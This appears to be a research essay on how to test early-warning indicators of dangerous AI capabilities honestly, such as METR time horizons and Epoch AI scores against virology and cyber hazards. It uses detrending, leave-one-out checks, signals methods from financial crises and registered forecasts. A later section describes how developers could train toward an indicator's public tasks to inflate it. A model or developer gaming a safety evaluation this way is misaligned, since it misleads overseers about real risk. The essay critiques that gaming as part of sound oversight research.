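The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what precaution a warning triggers. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the probability of the event is above C / L. If the loss is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, so up to 19 false alarms for every hit would be tolerable. Extra hazard tests may easily meet this standard, while a long release delay needs a more reliable warning. The loss is the hardest number to estimate. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm highly uncertain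 because there is so little historical and empirical data.

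## How to test a warning indicator honestly with few events

With only five events, an analyst's choices can affect the result more than the indicator does. For example, METR's o3 result counts as a hit if warnings stay open for a year, but as a false alarm if they expire after six months. An analyst who has seen the dates can pick the window that gives the preferred answer. The steps below remove most of that freedom.

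| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Write down the event, its level, the window and the indicator before looking at results | Choosing a level or window that turns a miss into a hit |
| Use only figures that were public on each date | Crediting an indicator with a warning nobody had |
| Remove the hazard's own tasks from the indicator | Letting the hazard predict itself |
| Compare the indicator with a forecast made from the date alone | Mistaking shared growth for foresight |
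| Repeat the test with each model release left out | Letting one model carry the result |
| List every indicator, window and level tried | Reporting only the lucky one |
| Count quiet periods as well as events | Rewarding an alarm that is always on |
| Freeze the rule and score it on new releases | Fitting the past |

The level that defines an event should be absolute. Howe forecast when small language models acquire an ability, and at first defined the event as reaching half of a run's highest score. That definition failed twice, once because an outlier late in training raised the highest score and so moved the event. The definition of the Cybench jump has a similar weakness, because "far above the old trend" depends on which models the analyst includes in the trend.

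### Using the figures of the day

METR changed its measurements twice in early 2026. In January it added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and o3's by 29%, while the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. On 3 March it corrected a fitting mistake. A penalty term had made every success curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

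METR first posted Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February, after it had changed the task suite, so only the correction affected that model's time horizon. The estimate fell 17%, from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes. That is a little over a quarter of a doubling, or about a month of progress if the horizon doubles every 120 days, and it is small compared with the model's very wide confidence interval.

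The change of suite is a more serious problem for a replay. In August 2025, METR gave GPT-5 an interval of 68 to 281 minutes. The long-run trend, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes and doubling every 207 days, predicted 97 minutes, so GPT-5 was not clearly above it. With the January figures, the trend starts at 60 minutes, doubles every 197 days and predicts 107 minutes, but GPT-5's interval is 117 to 480 minutes, entirely above the trend. An analyst using the January figures would therefore record a trend-break warning in August 2025, more than three months before the Cybench jump, even though no reader of METR's page could have seen it at the time.

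Figures from different months are also easy to mix by accident. Dividing the March figure for Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) by the January figure for Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) gives 2.25-fold growth. Using the February figures for both models gives 2.7-fold growth, and using the March figures, which put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes, gives 2.5-fold growth.

Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra also varied, from 166 in Lee's comparison to 169 in November. This is probably a revision, since each refit re-estimates every model from the benchmark results then available, but the two scores could also be for different settings of the model. Epoch AI's trend from its 1 September data predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Both scores fall within that interval, so the difference doesn't affect whether GPT-6 Astra was a trend break.

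The revision may matter for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. For its release date of 9 November, the September trend gives about 167.9, with an upper limit of about 173.9, so the score is roughly at the limit. But the score comes from November's fit and the limit from September's. If refitting raised the best models by three points, as it may have done for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 would have scored about 171 on the September scale, well inside the interval. Epoch AI reported the result as above trend, so it counts as a warning under the rule, though a weak one.

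Records of harm also change over time. Organisations keep adding and amending severity ratings after software vulnerabilities are disclosed, so when Epoch AI recounted the serious ones disclosed in 2025, the highest monthly total before Claude Mythos Preview rose from about 440 to about 490. A replay therefore needs dated copies of both the hazard data and the indicator.

The test also needs a rule for missing measurements. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that feed into assessments of autonomy risk, so the models without a measured horizon are not a random sample. The simplest rule is to list all of these models and count each as a case with no warning.

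### Beating the calendar

General ability and hazard scores both rise over time, so they correlate even if their causes are unrelated. An indicator therefore has to predict hazard scores better than the date does. Pimpale and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary benchmarks and found that their general scores predicted results somewhat better than release dates did.

The table makes the same comparison for virology, using nine models with scores on both the ECI (Epoch AI's values of 1 September 2026) and the Virology Capabilities Test. The last two columns show how far each model's scores are from straight lines fitted to the ECI and virology scores by release date. The ECI line rises by 12.5 points a year and the virology line by 12.7.

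| Model | Release | ECI | Virology, % | ECI minus trend | Virology minus trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 October 2024 | 134.3 | 33.6 | −3.3 | +1.2 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 35 | +3.1 | +0.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 141.8 | 31 | −0.1 | −5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 37.6 | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 43.8 | +3.4 | +5.3 |
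| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 144.4 | 43 | −3.0 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 146.9 | 40 | −2.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 48 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.7 | 52.0 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The ECI has a correlation of 0.87 with the virology score, but release date has a correlation of 0.88, so knowing only when each model came out would have predicted the score as well as knowing its general ability. When the time trend is removed from both the ECI and the virology score, their correlation falls to 0.34, with a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.84.

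Even that comparison uses two scores for the same finished model. Pairing each model's ECI deviation with the virology deviation of the next model in the table tests for advance notice, and gives a correlation of −0.04.

A sample of nine models from three companies is too small to rule out a useful relation, and refusals may have lowered some of the Claude scores. But nearly all of the 0.87 correlation comes from the passage of time, and a figure that high could persuade people they had a warning system.

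### Leaving out releases and listing every attempt

The detrended correlation in the virology example drops from 0.34 to 0.06 without o3 and rises to 0.52 without Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The positive relation depends almost entirely on o3, which did unusually well on both measures. The analyst should leave out whole releases, because chance can push all the scores from one release in the same direction. On the main record, leaving out o3 removes both of the time horizon's hits.

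Trying many indicators also makes it more likely that one will look perfect by chance. Between April 2025 and September 2026, 53% of random dates were followed by an event within 90 days. An indicator with no skill that gave three warnings would therefore have a 15% chance of being right every time (0.53³). If an analyst tried ten such indicators, and they were independent, the chance that at least one looked perfect would be about 80%. Real indicators overlap, which lowers the figure, but each extra window or danger level the analyst tries counts as another attempt, which raises it. Readers can't correct for this if they see only the best result.

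### The signals approach from financial crises

Economists have faced a similar problem for longer, and with more events. *The Twin Crises* (Kaminsky and Reinhart, 1999) studied 20 countries that together had 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises between 1970 and the mid-1990s. It tracked monthly indicators such as exports and foreign reserves. An indicator gives a signal in any month when it crosses its threshold. For currency crises, a signal is good if a crisis follows within 24 months, and noise otherwise.

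Every month belongs to one of four groups:

| | Crisis follows within the window | No crisis follows |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio is [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)], the share of quiet months with a signal divided by the share of pre-crisis months with a signal. If an indicator signals in 12 of 60 quiet months and 20 of 40 pre-crisis months, its ratio is 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.4. An indicator that signals at random has a ratio of about 1, no matter how many crises it signals before.

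Kaminsky and Reinhart chose the thresholds that gave the lowest noise-to-signal ratios in their own data. That is a sensible way to choose thresholds, but the same data are a poor test of them because some of the fit is luck. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* (1999), Berg and Pattillo tested how well three models proposed before 1997 would have forecast that year's Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third, the signals model, was somewhat informative but not reliable. Later crises can also have different causes from earlier ones, so even a real relation may not last.

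Counting quiet months also works well for AI, and it shows how little we can learn from the record. With a twelve-month window, there have been no quiet dates since April 2025, so B and D are both zero and the ratio is undefined. With a 90-day window there are quiet dates, but the only two warnings old enough to judge both fell on quiet dates, so A is zero and the ratio is infinite.

Kaminsky and Reinhart could pool 20 countries to look for one rule. Pooling AI companies in the same way would mostly count the same events several times, because the companies use similar methods and often release similar models within weeks of one another.

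### What repeatable training runs allow

Howe trained the same model repeatedly, which nobody can do with leading models. The main experiment used 30 small models that could learn to continue a repeated sequence and 15 that could not, either because their training data contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. All the work ran on a single consumer graphics card.

For the language models, Howe fixed each rule in a public, time-stamped record before starting the runs to test it. The study's general protocol allowed false alarms in at most 5% of runs where the ability never appeared, and required at least five such runs on each side of every data split. Howe forecast in advance that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 training steps after the alarm. This was correct in all 10 runs on a wider model with less repetition in its data, and in nine of 10 runs on a new artificial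 language.

Howe then tried to break the rule and succeeded by halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. This made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, so a rule based on a fixed number of steps failed. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm had come about 84% of the way to the step where the ability appeared, so Howe switched to a multiple. The new rule predicted that the ability would appear at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the alarm step. For an alarm at step 5,000, that means between steps 5,550 and 6,800. The revised rule was correct in all five runs at a learning rate that Howe had not used to develop it.

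In the artificial language designed to cause false alarms, it also helped to require a change in behaviour as well as the internal component. With both required, the alarm never went off in the 10 runs where the ability could not develop.

Howe also reports the failures, including a badly chosen measure of success. The original plan judged forecasts only by how well they ranked the runs, which could not distinguish the early alarm from the rule based on training loss. Lead time must now be reported alongside the ranking. The same requirement would expose most indicators that change at the same time as an AI hazard rather than before it.

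Even this experiment is small for its purpose. The final alarms never went off in the 33 runs where the ability could not appear, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 11%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 72 such runs without an alarm.

AI companies train each leading model once, so they have no otherwise identical copy that cannot learn to write exploits. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows what internal change comes first. Howe could not solve the problem with public models either. The Pythia family has published checkpoints from throughout training, but all five series acquired the ability at the same point, with one run per configuration, so there was no variation to forecast. Howe suggests building a library of models trained without what they would need to learn a given ability. Companies could do this with small models, but it is unclear whether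 the resulting alarms would work on large ones.

### Whether the scale can show a jump

A trend-break warning assumes that equal steps on the indicator mean equal gains in ability, which nobody has established for any measure of AI. In METR's February figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one 550 minutes longer. Measured in minutes, that step was larger than the whole distance from zero to Claude Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was much smaller than the gain from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 (1.4 doublings against 6.5). The ECI avoids units of time, but the size of its steps depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes for every benchmark.

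The two indicators could also be distorted in the same way. Both appear to speed up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Around then, many new benchmarks began to test reasoning, and the best models moved from METR's single-step tasks to its longer ones. If the reasoning benchmarks and longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration on both scales, and the agreement between the indicators would not confirm that progress had sped up.

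Nguyen and Fithian tested part of this by estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Their curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The more flexible curve gave better estimates than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy for held-out tasks, with most of the gain for models whose horizons were 2 to 15 minutes.

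*BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and found that the time humans take to complete a task explained 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two results are compatible because a line can fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

Nguyen and Fithian's other finding is more reassuring for METR. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where the figures in minutes are misleading. This may not hold for week-long tasks, where the curve could flatten or steepen again.

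A warning test should use score levels where possible, because a model that passes a stated score still passes after any rescaling that keeps models in the same order. Whether a model is "above trend" can depend on the scale, so the analyst should fix the scale in advance and check whether the result holds on another reasonable one.

### Training towards the test

Developers could also raise the indicator directly. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. The tasks' topics were public, and many of the tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. A company could train on similar material, perhaps for commercial reasons, and solving one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen its model's measured horizon.

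The post also suggested that METR's choice of curve produced the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that other curves give the same trend. He or she attributed the trend to raw scores that rise steadily and to tasks spread evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take to complete them. METR's side largely agreed with the post's main criticism. One of the original paper's authors listed the small number and narrow distribution of tasks near the top of the reasons people overrate time horizons.

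METR later checked whether the public tasks, which make up about 15% of its enlarged suite, were inflating its results. For most models, removing those tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5% to 10% at most, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them and suspects that the result shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

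The recent trend predicted about nine hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the most discussed candidate for a warning before Claude Mythos Preview. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 was below that trend.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin estimates that about a third of the tasks in METR's main collection have public solutions, a higher share than METR counted. Witkin also objects that METR found its human testers largely through its staff's contacts, paid them by the hour, and left the uncertainty in the testers' times out of its error bars. On a few problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintain it were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers.

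The last objection is partly testable. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the intervals around horizons widened by only 14%, and doubling times barely changed. METR roughly estimates that allowing for such errors would lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. Neither analysis shows whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler says could change the doubling time. Witkin's conclusion that the chart is beyond saving seems too strong for the trend, but fair as a warning against treating any single horizon as exact.

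Training models towards the indicator's tasks would not necessarily make it wrong about cyber hazards, since a model that has practised on security contests may well be more dangerous. But the indicator would then be partly a cyber test, and a rise in it would not be evidence about virology. Recalculating the horizon without its cybersecurity tasks would show how much of any cyber warning came from the remaining tasks.

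### Registering forecasts before a release

Most of these problems come from testing indicators on past events. If a forecast is published with a date, nobody has to reconstruct what people knew at the time, and its author can't choose the warning level after seeing the score. Epoch AI's September trend is close to a registered forecast of general ability. It gives a predicted score and interval for each week until January 2027, but it doesn't link those scores to any hazard.

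A useful entry would name the hazard test, the level, the deadline and the probability, along with the version of the indicator used, because Kinniment and colleagues changed METR's tasks again in November. Each entry also needs a rival forecast based only on the date. Suppose the indicator gives a 70% chance that the next model will pass a level, and the date-only forecast gives 40%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the model passes and 0 if it fails. If the model passes, the indicator scores 0.09 and the date-only forecast scores 0.36. If it fails, the scores are 0.49 and 0.16. Lower scores are better, and the scoring penalizes forecasters who exaggerate.

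Forecasters should predict scores as well as threshold crossings, so that every tested release supplies some evidence, including the many that cross no threshold. A company that can't discuss an unreleased model could still publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecast and reveal the text after the release.

Registering forecasts in advance doesn't increase the number of events available to test them. Events have recently occurred roughly once every five and a half months. At that rate, luck alone would produce five 90-day warnings in a row that were each followed by an event about 4% of the time. Collecting those five would take more than two years, and forecasts that nobody writes down before the next release won't count towards them.
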